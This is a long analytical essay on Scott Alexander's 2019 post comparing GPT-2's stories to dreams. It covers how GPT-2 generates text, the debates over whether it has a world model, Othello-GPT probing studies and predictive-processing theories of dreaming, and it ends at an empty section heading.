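# Scott Alexander's "Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?" and the competence of GPT-2

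## GPT-2 and what the post says about it

On 18 February 2019 Scott Alexander published a short essay, *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. It discussed GPT-2, a program that continues any text a user types in. The research company OpenAI had announced GPT-2 four days earlier. Alexander argued that a program trained only to predict text ends up with a rough picture of the world that the text describes. He also argued that GPT-2's stories resemble dreams because the program and the sleeping brain are doing the same thing.

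Scott Alexander is the pen name of a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area who started the blog in 2013. By 2019 it was one of the main meeting places of the rationalist community, a loose movement of people interested in probability, cognitive bias and sound reasoning, many of whom also worried about the risks of advanced AI. The blog's admirers include Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Alexander wrote about GPT-2 again in a 19 February 2019 follow-up about general intelligence, a March 2019 post on machine-written poetry, and *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* in January 2020.

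### How GPT-2 produces text

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Alexander doesn't go into whether tokens are words or letters ("this part is complicated"), but they are somewhere in between. A common word gets its own token, while a rare word is split into fragments. Radford, Wu and colleagues describe a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper released with the model.

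Probabilities for single tokens give a probability for a whole text by multiplication. For a text made of the tokens s₁, s₂, …, sₙ,

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". Training has a single goal, which is to make this product high for text that people really wrote. The model assigns probabilities to the next token of a web page, the training procedure compares them with the token that actually comes next, and it then shifts the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) so that the right token would have scored a little higher. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of 14 February, the company put the size of GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters and its training text at 8 million web pages, or 40 gigabytes. It was a scaled-up version of an earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times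 the parameters and more than ten times the data.

Radford and colleagues chose the pages by following Reddit links that had earned at least three "karma", the discussion site's score for approving votes. They then removed duplicates and all Wikipedia articles. This left a large sample of what Reddit's users up to the end of 2017 had found interesting or funny enough to approve of. OpenAI listed *The Lord of the Rings* among the topics well represented in it.

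The network is a transformer, a design from 2017. It turns each token into a list of 1,600 numbers and passes the lists through 48 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates a token's list with information from the tokens before it, weighted according to what those tokens are. If the latest word is "his", a name forty words back can count for more than the word just before it. Attention reaches back over a context window of 1,024 tokens, perhaps 750 English words. Each of the three samples Alexander quotes fits in that window along with its prompt, so the mistakes in them did not come from the network losing access to the beginning.

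A predictor becomes a writer when its output goes back in as input. Alexander's own example of a human prediction, "I have a little ___", serves just as well for the machine. Suppose that the model, given those four words, assigns the probabilities in the middle column (the numbers are invented):

| Next token | Probability | After cutting to the top three |
|---|---|---|
| sister | 0.20 | 0.50 |
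| problem | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| dog | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| all others together | 0.60 | 0 |

OpenAI used top-k sampling, in which the program keeps only the k likeliest tokens, scales up their probabilities to sum to one, and uses them to draw a token at random. The table uses k = 3, while Radford and colleagues used k = 40 for the sample continuations in their appendix. If the program draws "problem", it appends the word and starts again from "I have a little problem", where "with" might now get a probability of 0.4 and a full stop 0.2. Repeating this a few hundred times produces an essay. The program never revises an earlier token, so an unlucky draw stays in the text and affects every later prediction.

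Alexander describes the program as choosing the "most likely/ most appropriate next word", which leaves out the dice. They matter. When Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of the Gettysburg Address, which occurs about 40 times in the training pages, and always took the likeliest token, the model recited the speech. When they drew at random, it followed Lincoln for a while and typically drifted off within 100 to 200 tokens, in a similar style. (Human readers vary too. In the comments under the post, people reported filling Alexander's blank with "list", "teapot" and "dreidel".)

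Alexander writes that GPT-2 is "not just some Markov chain". A Markov chain for text, in this sense, is a table of counts. The programmer picks a memory length, say two words, and records which words follow each pair in a large body of text. Such a program treats "I have a little" and "she comes from a little" as the same context, since both end in "a little". A longer memory would help, but the text soon has too few examples of each sequence. Radford and colleagues found that, on average, only 3.2% of the eight-word sequences in several standard test texts occurred anywhere in GPT-2's training pages. A table with an eight-word memory would have no entry for the rest. GPT-2's transformer computes its probabilities instead of looking them up, so it can respond sensibly to a sequence that nobody has written before.

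One commenter, Gerry Quinn, replied that GPT-2 was still "fundamentally a fancy Markov Chain". Strictly speaking, this is true, because the next token depends on at most the last 1,024 tokens, which makes GPT-2 a Markov chain whose state is that whole window. But the definition covers any generator with a finite memory, however good, so we can infer very little from it about what GPT-2 can do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, commenting on the same page, was impressed by how "non-Markovian" the samples felt, because they kept hammering away at the assigned theme, like a mediocre student angling for a C-.

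For firmer evidence, Alexander sends readers to section 3.3 of the technical paper, which reports results on a test called LAMBADA. Models must supply the last word of a passage, which a person needs at least 50 tokens of context to predict. Earlier language models had scored 19%. GPT-2 scored 52.66%, and 63.24% once Radford and colleagues added a filter to exclude very common words such as "the"; people score above 95%. The result is good evidence that GPT-2 is more than a ten-word Markov chain, but weaker evidence for Alexander's further statement that it "forms an idea of where the discussion is going". LAMBADA measures whether a model uses earlier text, and most of GPT-2's wrong answers were words that could have continued the sentence but not ended it.

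### Where the samples came from

OpenAI held back the full model, citing the danger of fake news, impersonation and spam, and at first released only a much smaller one. Outsiders therefore had to judge GPT-2 largely by text that the company had picked. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI described the samples as "hand-chosen" and admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking". It had chosen which prompts to show as well as which continuation of each prompt to keep.

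OpenAI published the number of tries behind each sample in the first round, and an archived copy of *Better Language Models and Their Implications* preserves these labels. The essay on the causes of the Civil War took five tries, while the battle scene with Legolas and Gimli and the passage about GPT-2 itself each took one. Alexander doesn't mention these counts. A speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and a rant against recycling took 25 tries each. The eight samples on the page took 70 tries in total, so OpenAI published about one in nine of the continuations it generated, not counting any for prompts it dropped. OpenAI estimated that about half of the continuations on familiar topics were reasonable, but the model could do badly on highly technical ones.

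Still, selection does not account for all of GPT-2's apparent competence. The appendix to the technical paper includes unselected continuations of randomly chosen articles. For one, Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 a 768-token passage from an article about Spain, ending at the heading "Reconquista and Imperial era". The model's continuation is fluent and keeps to the Reconquista throughout, but it credits a nonexistent Ferdinand IX with a victory at Poitiers in 1189. The smallest model in the family, given the same text, changed the subject to the Danube and a King Alfred II of Sweden. In this example, at least, GPT-2 wrote fluently and stayed on topic without OpenAI's staff selecting the output, but it was not accurate.

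The Civil War sample has the same mixture. Alexander finds in it "a rudimentary understanding of how the Civil War worked". It mentions slavery, states' rights, secession, the Confederate flag and four real battlefields, one of them twice in different spellings. But it attributes a remark John Adams made in 1798 to Thomas Jefferson in 1791. It also describes the founders as not much concerned with states' rights, then in the next sentence explains the war as a reaction against federal power over the states. A reader could learn from this which topics are associated with the Civil War, but little about why anyone fought it. That is closer to the modest lesson Alexander mentions before his bolder one, that texts about the war "use the word 'Confederate' a lot". GPT-2 also did poorly on Radford and colleagues' test of factual recall, giving the exact answer to 4.1% of the questions, though it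 answered 63.1% correctly among the 1% where its confidence was highest.

Several commenters thought the essay sounded like the work of a bored pupil, and one thought the model was responding to the words "For today's homework assignment" in the prompt. The full sample slightly weakens this reading. It opens with a byline, "By Donny Ferguson", and ends with a paragraph about the South and the Industrial Revolution, both of which Alexander left out. A byline is more typical of an opinion column than of homework, and asides like "as you well know" suit a columnist at least as well as a schoolchild.

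Alexander's essay closes with a few bland sentences from GPT-2's sample about itself, on building language systems "without task-specific training data". He says the AI wrote them "when asked to describe itself", but this is wrong. The prompt, as OpenAI published it, was two paragraphs of the company's own description of GPT-2, with no question or instruction. The model continued the description with a caption for a figure that does not exist, a plan to use text from *The New York Times*, and then the lines Alexander quotes. The "we" in those lines refers to a team of researchers, and the key phrase is almost a copy of the prompt, which described learning "without needing task-specific training data".

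A commenter named sclmlw suspected that the lines were a coincidence and that readers were finding meaning in them after the fact. The real prompt explains them without coincidence, because research prose is usually followed by more research prose. Sarah Constantin, in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, included the same lines among GPT-2 passages that stop making sense on close reading. The second sentence begins "That is", as though restating the first, but training data for a task and explicit rules for producing text are different things.

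### The argument

Alexander's case does not stand or fall with that last sample. Its steps are these:

1. **Modelling language requires modelling the world.** A program that has to predict how texts about a war or about Middle-earth continue will pick up something about wars and Middle-earth, whether or not anybody meant it to.
2. **The brain is also a prediction machine.** It constantly predicts what the senses will deliver next, and it forms concepts because they help. Someone who hears chirping and has the concept "bird" can expect a winged animal nearby. Alexander grants that it would be an exaggeration to call this all the brain does.
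3. **Dreaming is prediction without outside correction.** In waking life the senses keep the brain's predictions in line. In sleep the predictions run on alone. Alexander takes this from a paper by Allan Hobson, Charles Hong and Karl Friston.
4. **So GPT-2's stories resemble dreams.** The program starts from a prompt and continues with nothing to check it, much as a sleeper may start from the events of the day.

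The conclusion about dreams depends little on the claim about world models, since a program with no model of anything could also run on without correction. The claim matters for the question of how much a text predictor can come to know, and it should be judged by whether it helps answer that question.

Alexander also points out a gap in his own argument. A lack of correction explains why predictions might stray from the facts, but not why they would stray in the way dreams do, where Aragorn may also be one's old maths teacher, which Alexander says "is a terrible thing to predict". To fill the gap, he turns to neuroscience and machine learning that he says he does not "really understand". Hobson, Hong and Friston propose that dreaming serves to simplify the brain's model of the world, and he comments, "I don't understand this argument at all". Acquaintances in machine learning told him about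 Boltzmann machines and the wake-sleep algorithm, which generate made-up data during training, and he does not "entirely understand these either".

His remaining, simpler suggestion is that this may just be what bad prediction machines sound like, and that GPT-2 and a brain at five per cent of capacity are both bad prediction machines. The idea is attractive, but it undercuts the essay's boldest claim, that GPT-2 "works the same way as the dreaming brain", because two poor predictors can make the same kinds of mistake without working the same way.

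## Whether the Tolkien story shows a model of the world

Alexander's main evidence that a text predictor learns about the world is the battle scene with Legolas and Gimli. OpenAI supplied one sentence, in which the two advance on some orcs with a war cry, and GPT-2 wrote the rest.

The orcs respond with "claws, claws, and claws", and even Elrond has to retreat. Gimli tells somebody, "You are in good hands, dwarf". The orcs turn into "a blood-soaked quagmire", the battle goes on for hours, and two of the largest orcs attack Aragorn. Then the fighting stops, and Aragorn, Gimli, Legolas and Gandalf take turns promising to remember the day. Aragorn draws his sword, the Battle of Fangorn is won, and the company marches out of the thicket. In the last paragraph "the Two Rings" return to Rivendell, where Frodo wakes and finds a farewell note on his pillow.

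Alexander writes that "the big picture is beautiful". GPT-2 picks up the Middle-earth setting from two names and adds Aragorn, Gandalf and a Ring, none of which the prompt mentions. The events come in a sensible order: the heroes attack, the orcs defend themselves, a battle follows, and the characters make speeches about it afterward. The story also fits the genre, since good defeats evil.

He also thinks "the details are a mess". Characters appear and disappear. Gandalf calls this the last battle in Middle-earth, but that has no effect on the story. The scene jumps to Rivendell for no clear reason. The number of Rings keeps changing too. Frodo's note mentions "the Ring", then "the two rings", then "the ring" again, and ends by hoping that "the Two Rings" will never break.

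Michael Watts, a commenter on Slate Star Codex, made a longer list of problems in the story. Gimli was "in the thick of the battle but hadn't taken part in it", although he had been among the first to charge and had killed an orc. The orcs fall in the time it takes to say two words, yet the battle lasts for hours. The story applies the word "quagmire" to the army, but a quagmire is a kind of ground, so the word would better suit the battlefield. Two dead orcs lie "for miles and miles". Gimli, a dwarf, calls the elf Legolas "dwarf".

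Some of these examples are weaker than others. Another commenter, MugaSofer, replied that the orcs' blood could well make a quagmire and called the phrase poetic. The story doesn't say whom Gimli is talking to, and the bodies stretching for miles could be the whole orc army. But the story also has errors that neither list includes. After everyone has finished discussing the battle, Aragorn wins it by drawing his sword. And, as Sarah Constantin noticed, the morning mist clears just as day turns to dusk.

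Apart from one garbled sentence about a wounded orc, the English is fine. Most of the sentences could appear in a real fantasy novel. Where they go wrong, it is because they don't fit what earlier sentences said.

### Three meanings of "understanding"

Alexander says that the AI "understands the reference to Legolas and Gimli". This could mean at least three things:

- **Association:** knowing which words, topics and events tend to go together.
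- **State tracking:** keeping an up-to-date record of the things described, so that an orc who dies stays dead.
- **Reference:** connecting words to things outside the text, as a person connects "dusk" with fading light.

The story is good evidence of association. Association accounts for everything Alexander praises, including the order of events, because battles in fantasy usually come before the speeches about them. The skill is not trivial, since GPT-2 had to identify the right fictional world from two names and stay in it for several hundred words.

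The story is mostly evidence against GPT-2's ability to track state. Keeping track of the Rings takes a single number, and the model lost it within one short letter. It has small successes, such as Legolas taking up Gimli's promise to keep the memory alive "as long as we live", but a model could do that by copying from the line before. The errors don't prove that GPT-2 kept no record, because the program draws its tokens at random and "Two" may have been a word that the model rated as unlikely. A single story can't show whether the model had no record or had one but an unlikely word was drawn anyway.

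The story is not evidence for or against the idea that GPT-2's words refer to things in the world. Middle-earth is also an odd test of this, since no human reader has met a dwarf, and what we know about Gimli comes from books and films. The difference between GPT-2 and a person would lie in ordinary words like "mist" and "dusk", which name things people have seen.

### The objections of 2019

Watts concluded from the errors that GPT-2 "has Wernicke's aphasia", a language disorder caused by brain damage. Patients with this disorder speak fluently and grammatically but convey little meaning, whereas patients with Broca's aphasia know what words mean but can barely put a sentence together.

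He explained the difference with an example about a lion. Asked which animal is dead if a tiger killed a lion, a speaker can answer from the grammar and the link between the words "kill" and "dead". Pointing to the lion at a zoo requires knowing what a lion is. On Watts's account, a Wernicke's patient can easily answer the question but might be unable to point to the lion.

The comparison is medically shaky. Watts quotes a description of the disorder that includes patients who can't understand even the simplest sentences. He also says that these patients have extreme difficulty producing a particular noun, but GPT-2 does this well, since Elrond, Fangorn and Rivendell all come from the right book. The comparison works better as a description of how the samples read, because they are fluent but their content is unreliable.

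The zoo test is about reference, and the replies to Watts focused on it. A commenter named whereamigoing asked about a person who can hear but cannot see or feel touch, and who would also know many words mainly through other words. Watts answered that such a person still gets hungry and still knows individual people. He argued that definitions have to end somewhere outside language. If all you know is that wugs are young voozes and voozes are old wugs, you know very little about either. Another commenter, jp, agreed that GPT-2 lacked reference, but thought that a system already has a good deal of meaning if it has synonyms and opposites and can tell which sentences follow from others.

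Watts then blamed all the story's problems on GPT-2 having "no model of the world". That conclusion doesn't follow from a lack of reference, since a spreadsheet can keep a perfect count of Rings without any connection to a real ring. If GPT-2 loses count, the problem is its state tracking, and giving it sight and hearing might not help.

The writer Freddie deBoer made a similar objection in the comments. "There is no model of the world", he wrote, only "probabilistic associations between terms". Another commenter, whereamigoing, asked what else a model of the world is. A third, deciusbrutus, suggested an intuition about how the terms would interact in novel contexts. He added that the standard for what counts as "novel" keeps shifting, but his answer can still be tested. We can train a network on some situations and try it on others. We can also check whether its associations link words directly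 to other words or go through internal numbers that represent the state of things.

Constantin objected that readers can miss the errors in GPT-2's writing. When she skimmed OpenAI's samples they all looked normal, but when she concentrated she found absurdities, such as a species of unicorn named for its "distinctive horn" that has four horns in the next sentence. Some of her acquaintances couldn't find anything wrong even when she asked them to look. She compared the samples to what the economist Robin Hanson calls "babbling", talk that relies on simple correlations between words, which he thinks makes up much of polite conversation and most of what median students learn. Her evidence is anecdotal, but it is a reason to discount some of Alexander's praise for the big picture, because readers who know Tolkien will fill in gaps without noticing and may supply some of the coherence themselves.

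The blogger nostalgebraist drew a more flattering conclusion from the same mixture of fluency and nonsense. In 2019 he complained that scholars of language were ignoring GPT-2, which he considered a remarkable result. Around 2001, researchers were struggling to get neural networks to model just the English past tense. GPT-2 handled tense, agreement, nested clauses and style all at once, and in his view it did so without knowing anything, since it had never seen a dog, only the letters d-o-g. If he was right, much of what we consider skill with language can exist without thought.

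Alexander and nostalgebraist were both impressed by GPT-2, but Alexander holds that modelling language "necessarily involves modeling the world", while nostalgebraist took GPT-2 as proof that a program can write well with no world model. About a year later, nostalgebraist reviewed his own essay. He still thought GPT-2 was valuable evidence about language, but he no longer believed that the transformer was specially suited to it, since work by OpenAI in 2020 had shown similar behaviour with images, video and mathematics. He also admitted making some claims for their emotional appeal without fully believing them. None of his corrections deals with whether GPT-2 had a world model, a question he and everyone else in the debate had judged from its output.

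### What the test scores add

Alexander's own choice of evidence was LAMBADA, the test of guessing a passage's last word, on which GPT-2 scored 63.24% at best. Radford and colleagues also give its perplexity, a measure of how much the right words surprise a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ)),

where p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of N correct words. GPT-2's perplexity was 8.6, about the uncertainty of a choice among 8.6 equally likely words. The previous best was 99.8. Memorised passages don't account for this, since accuracy falls only to 62.9% without the items that overlap with the training pages.

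However, 81% of the answers appear earlier in the passage, so a model that can pick out a suitable word from the text will do well. GPT-2 showed the same skill in the Tolkien story, where it kept bringing back Legolas and Gimli. It can often reuse their names without keeping track of what has happened to them.

The Winograd Schema Challenge comes closer to testing whether GPT-2 has a model of the world. Each item contains an ambiguous pronoun, and changing a word or two changes what the pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large", "it" is the trophy. If "large" is replaced with "small", "it" is the suitcase. To test a language model, researchers put each candidate in place of the pronoun and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. GPT-2 got 70.70% of 273 items right, seven percentage points above the previous record. Guessing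 would give 50%, so GPT-2 scored what a system would get on average by answering 41% of the items correctly and guessing the rest. Radford and colleagues found only one item whose answer the training pages gave away.

When whereamigoing cited this result as evidence of meaning, Watts disagreed. In English sentences about things not fitting, the thing that is too large is the subject of "fit", and the thing that is too small comes after "into". Someone who had read enough of these sentences could correctly pick the trophy without knowing what size is. The two versions of the sentence have the same grammar, but the trophy and the suitcase have different grammatical roles.

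He is right about the trophy, but as a general explanation this requires a separate regularity for every verb and every pair of adjectives. At some point it is simpler to learn that a container has to be bigger than its contents, which is a small piece of a world model. We can't tell from a score of 70.70% whether GPT-2 had learned the separate regularities or the general rule.

### Looking inside a network

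Another approach is to examine the numbers inside a network as it works. The classic example is *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained a small GPT-style network on the board game Othello. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 tiles. Each move must trap at least one enemy disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

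The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, with an arbitrary token for each tile. Nobody gave it the rules, the board or the colours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. It still made illegal predictions just 0.02% of the time on games that weren't in its training data, so it can't have been repeating memorised games. This experiment is close to the test that deciusbrutus suggested.

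Had the network worked out the board? To find out, they used a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a fact off a network's internal numbers. The procedure goes like this:

1. Give the network the moves of an unfinished game, and record the 512 numbers that one of its layers produces at the last move. Call this list x.
2. Use an ordinary program to work out whether a given tile is really empty, black or white.
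3. Do this for many positions, and train the probe to predict the state of the tile from x alone. The network itself doesn't change.
4. Test the probe on positions that it wasn't trained on.
5. Repeat everything with a network whose weights are random.

The last step matters because x contains traces of the moves, and a powerful probe might reconstruct the board from these by itself. Such a probe should also succeed with the random network.

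Li and colleagues first tried linear probes, softmax(Wx), which only weight and add the numbers before turning the totals into probabilities. These were wrong at least 20.4% of the time. They then added a layer, making the probe softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The error rate fell to 1.7% at the trained network's seventh layer, but stayed at or above 25.4% on the random network. The trained network had evidently computed the board, though in a form that seemed hard to read.

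*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network stores each tile in a simple form, as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. A linear probe can read this easily. The earlier probes had tested for black and white, which switch between "mine" and "yours" with every move.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the stored board and looked at what happened to the predictions. Suppose that tile E6 is white. They measured the gap L between the probe's reading and a board on which E6 is black, and then adjusted the internal numbers in small steps to reduce it:

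x′ = x − α × ∂L/∂x,

where α sets the size of the step. They did this at the fourth layer and at every layer after it, since otherwise the later layers would partly restore the white disc from the record of earlier moves. The list of moves stayed the same. If the network used its stored board, it should now predict the moves that are legal when E6 is black.

The predictions mostly matched the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, they contained an average of 0.12 errors (illegal moves included or legal ones left out), compared with 2.68 without the change. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can produce, and the predictions averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. It is hard to see how a list of which moves tend to follow which could give the right answer for an impossible board.

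In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models, including GPT-2, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board when trained on the game.

So deBoer's objection fails as a general claim about programs that predict the next token. But Alexander's "necessarily" has little support either. In Othello, the board determines which moves are legal, so a network that gets the board wrong soon gets its predictions wrong. In a fantasy story, the number of Rings affects the probability of very few words. A model can improve its predictions much more by learning about orcs, swords and speeches, so we should expect it to learn those first.

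### Boxes and variables

Experiments with ordinary sentences have found a less complete model of the world than experiments with Othello did. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on short texts about objects in seven boxes. All three were larger than GPT-2 but well behind the best models of 2026. In one of these texts, an apple might start in Box 0 and a peach in Box 1. A watch is then added to Box 1, the apple is moved there too, and the text ends with "Box 1 contains the".

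Tang and colleagues used probes on one of the models, CodeLlama-13B, to try to read off where every object was at the end of the text. For objects mentioned in the text, accuracy stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes that only had to detect whether an object was in the box in question reached nearly 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that the model gathers the relevant facts when the question arrives, rather than updating a picture of the boxes as it reads.

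The models also handled removals crudely, marking an object as gone regardless of which box it had been in. This works when there is only one object of each kind, as in the standard version of the test. Tang and colleagues correctly predicted that it would fail in other cases. When the text described removing a hat from Box 0 although the hat was in Box 3, CodeLlama wrongly dropped it from Box 3 in 84% of cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. When a peach was taken out of one box and then put into another, CodeLlama lost track of it 62% of the time, but Llama only 1%. Erasing the mark inside the network restored the hat in 66% of CodeLlama's failures, which is good evidence that the mark caused them.

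If GPT-2 gathered its facts in the same way, it kept no running account of what Gimli had done, so the phrase "hadn't taken part in it" contradicted nothing in the model.

Models can learn better methods when trained on the right task. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to give the order of a set of objects after a series of swaps. The models consistently learned one of two methods, which differed in robustness. One resembles an "associative scan", which combines neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs of pairs, so that eight swaps take three rounds. Tang and colleagues suspect that their own models had less need to learn such a method, because the texts about boxes name every object explicitly and the models can look it up.

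The best models of 2026 do much better, but not at everything. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts the changes that a system might have to follow into four levels of difficulty. The examples from fiction here are only illustrations:

| Kind of change | In code | In a story | Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | let x = 4 | There is one Ring | Do well |
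| Overwritten | x = 4, later x = 2 | The battle is on, then over | Do well |
| Changed from its old value | x = x + 5 | Gimli's count of dead orcs | Get much worse as the sequence grows |
| Set from another variable | swap x and y | Two heroes trade swords | Get much worse, to near zero on the hardest problems |

The benchmark includes sequences of up to about 64,000 changes, far more than a story would need. GPT-2 got confused about the Rings at the easiest level of this scale, where a value never changes after the text sets it.

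## Whether GPT-2 writes as a sleeping brain dreams

Alexander describes the brain as a prediction machine, a view known as predictive processing. In the best-known version, predictive coding, each level of the brain sends a prediction to the level below, and any error in the prediction is sent back up. Someone who hears a rustle in a hedge may expect a cat. If a blackbird comes out, the error reaches the higher levels and the expectation changes within a fraction of a second. During sleep, the brain turns down the signals from the senses, while the higher levels keep predicting.

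GPT-2 has rough counterparts to waking and dreaming. When it processes text that a person wrote, each real token replaces the model's guess, so a bad guess doesn't affect the next one. Once the prompt ends, the model continues from its own guesses, without outside input to correct them.

GPT-2's writing only partly matches dreaming. The sleeping brain still takes in some sensation. Peter, a commenter on Slate Star Codex, described a car passenger who fell asleep with his eyes open while passing orange sodium lights and dreamed of orange fireworks, though another commenter suspected that sleepers make up such links as they wake. The sleeping brain also keeps learning. In *Virtual reality and consciousness inference in dreaming*, the paper Alexander relies on, Hobson, Hong and Friston (2014) argue that errors keep passing between the brain's middle levels during dreams and changing the connections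 there. GPT-2 computes no errors while it writes, and its parameters did not change as it wrote the Tolkien story.

Even if the two processes were alike, that might not explain the muddled plots. A novelist also predicts without correction from the senses, since nobody can look up and see whether an invented dwarf took part in an invented battle, but competent novelists keep track of their characters. Lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, recover some of their waking judgement while still asleep and mostly cut off from the world. Something besides the lack of sensory input must therefore contribute to dream logic.

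Alexander's claim that GPT-2's writing resembles dreams is better supported. According to Hobson and colleagues, dreamers are confused about time, place and other people, though not about who they are, and can hardly reason. In a dream Hobson recorded in 2011, he watched a series of shootings he had arranged in an elegant apartment, began to worry about the police, and was suddenly holding a badly made rifle himself. GPT-2's story also gets time, place and other people wrong. But some dreams are more coherent. *Constructive episodic simulation in dreams* describes several theories that treat dreams as fairly realistic simulations of waking life. Scott Aaronson found OpenAI's samples much more structured than his own dreams.

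### Comparisons with brain recordings

Researchers have compared GPT-2 with human brains, though the people were awake. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues tested 43 language models against brain recordings of people reading or listening. They fitted a formula that predicts brain responses from a model's internal numbers, then tested it on responses they had held back. The best transformers, including GPT-2, predicted nearly all the non-noise variation in responses to sentences. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain responses better.

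Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, recorded brain activity from electrodes in nine patients as they listened to a half-hour podcast. They found signals related to the next word before the patients heard it, and a response to surprise after they heard it.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues criticized this method after reanalysing the data that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. Earlier analyses had shuffled the recordings before splitting them into fitting and testing sets, so neighbouring moments often ended up in different sets. Because brain activity changes slowly, a crude feature that encoded only closeness in time beat the language models with this split. The near-perfect scores are therefore poor evidence that brains and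 GPT-2 work alike, though brains may still predict words. The people in these studies also had a text or a voice to correct them, which a dreamer lacks.

*Dreams Are More "Predictable" Than You Think* (2023) used the smallest GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of dream reports, and found them more predictable than people might expect. That is interesting for people who analyse dream reports by computer, but it tells us little about dreaming, because people write the reports while awake, and a sentence like "then I was back at my old school" is easy to predict even if the event is odd.

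### Simplifying the model at night

Hobson, Hong and Friston set out to explain what dreaming is for. They assume that the brain tries to minimise a quantity called free energy. Hopkins (2016), in *Free Energy and Virtual Reality in Neuroscience and Psychoanalysis*, gives the formula in words:

free energy = complexity − accuracy.

Accuracy measures how well the brain's beliefs account for what the senses delivered. Complexity measures how far those beliefs had to move from where they stood before. If p(s) is the earlier belief in a state of affairs s, q(s) is the new belief and o is the observation, then

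F = Σ q(s) log[q(s)/p(s)] − Σ q(s) log p(o | s).

Invented numbers can illustrate Alexander's example of a chirping noise. You start with even odds that a bird is nearby. The probability of hearing such a chirp is 90% if there is a bird and 10% if there isn't. After hearing the chirp, how strongly should you believe that a bird is nearby?

| New belief in a bird | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
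|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −1.204 | 1.204 |
| 90% | 0.368 | −0.325 | 0.693 |
| 99% | 0.637 | −0.127 | 0.764 |

The best value is 90%, which is also what ordinary probability theory gives. Refusing to change your mind loses too much accuracy, and near-certainty adds too much complexity.

The same trade-off applies to the brain's connections, which store what it has learned. A brain that adjusts thousands of connections to fit every detail of one day will predict the next day badly. Statisticians call this overfitting. During sleep the brain has no observations to explain, so the accuracy term drops out and the brain can work only on reducing complexity. Hobson and colleagues think it does this by pruning redundant connections.

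Alexander objected that "the world is a uniform gray void" is also a very simple model, and that "its only flaw is not matching the data". He has a point, because if we ignore the table's accuracy column, the top row ranks best and the best policy would be to learn nothing.

Hobson and Friston had already given most of an answer in an earlier paper, *Waking and dreaming consciousness* (2012). A brain can simplify its model after the data are in. The day's evidence has changed the strength of its connections, and at night the brain removes those too weak to justify keeping. To reach the gray void, it would have to remove the strong ones as well. This method works only because a connection's strength is a proxy for accuracy, so the 2014 paper's claim that the sleeping brain can ignore accuracy is misleading.

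One of Alexander's readers, a commenter named lecw who had studied machine learning, had a similar idea. He or she pointed out that learning well means losing some accuracy about the past, specifically about details that were true only by circumstance. If the brain learns each day's events in detail and then forgets everything a little, the accidents of one day fade while whatever recurs gets reinforced. If this is right, dreams should get wilder towards morning, which researchers could check.

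Two others, Ketil and StevieT, addressed Alexander's other puzzle, why simplifying a model should involve running nonsense through it. Engineers often want to replace a large, slow network with a small, fast one that does the same job. They can feed arbitrary inputs to the large network and train the small one to copy its answers. The inputs needn't be realistic, because the small network is learning the large one's answers. This would explain the nonsense, but it requires a second network, and Ketil saw no reason to think brains work this way.

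The neuroscientist Erik Hoel also starts from overfitting, but he proposes that the strangeness of dreams has a function. On his overfitted brain hypothesis, as *REM refines and rescues memory representations* summarises it, dreams feed the brain corrupted inputs so that it doesn't fit its waking experience too closely. Engineers add noise to training data for a similar reason. On this view, an Aragorn who is also a maths teacher would be useful because he is unlike anyone the dreamer will meet. Hobson and colleagues give a different account, in which a simpler model covers a wider range of situations and dreams rehearse that range.

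Whichever theory is right about brains, it is hard to apply to GPT-2. Radford and colleagues reported that all four sizes of the model still underfitted their training pages and that more training was still improving their predictions on unseen pages, so overfitting was not the problem. Writing a story also changes nothing in GPT-2, so the story can't simplify the model or protect it from anything.

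Hobson and colleagues offer an explanation of dream logic that might also apply to GPT-2, but they base it on brain scans rather than free energy. During REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, part of the frontal cortex becomes less active. They suggest that dreams can violate the order of time because this region no longer imposes a narrative. Consistent with this, frontal activity is lowest in ordinary dreams, higher in lucid dreams and highest in waking. The commenter ASparklingViking reached much the same idea from GPT-2's samples, which felt like "prediction without narrative". The commenter suggested that waking people might have a "continuity enforcer" running on top of the predictor. If so, GPT-2 and the dreamer might be alike because both lack one.

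### Networks that dream as part of their training

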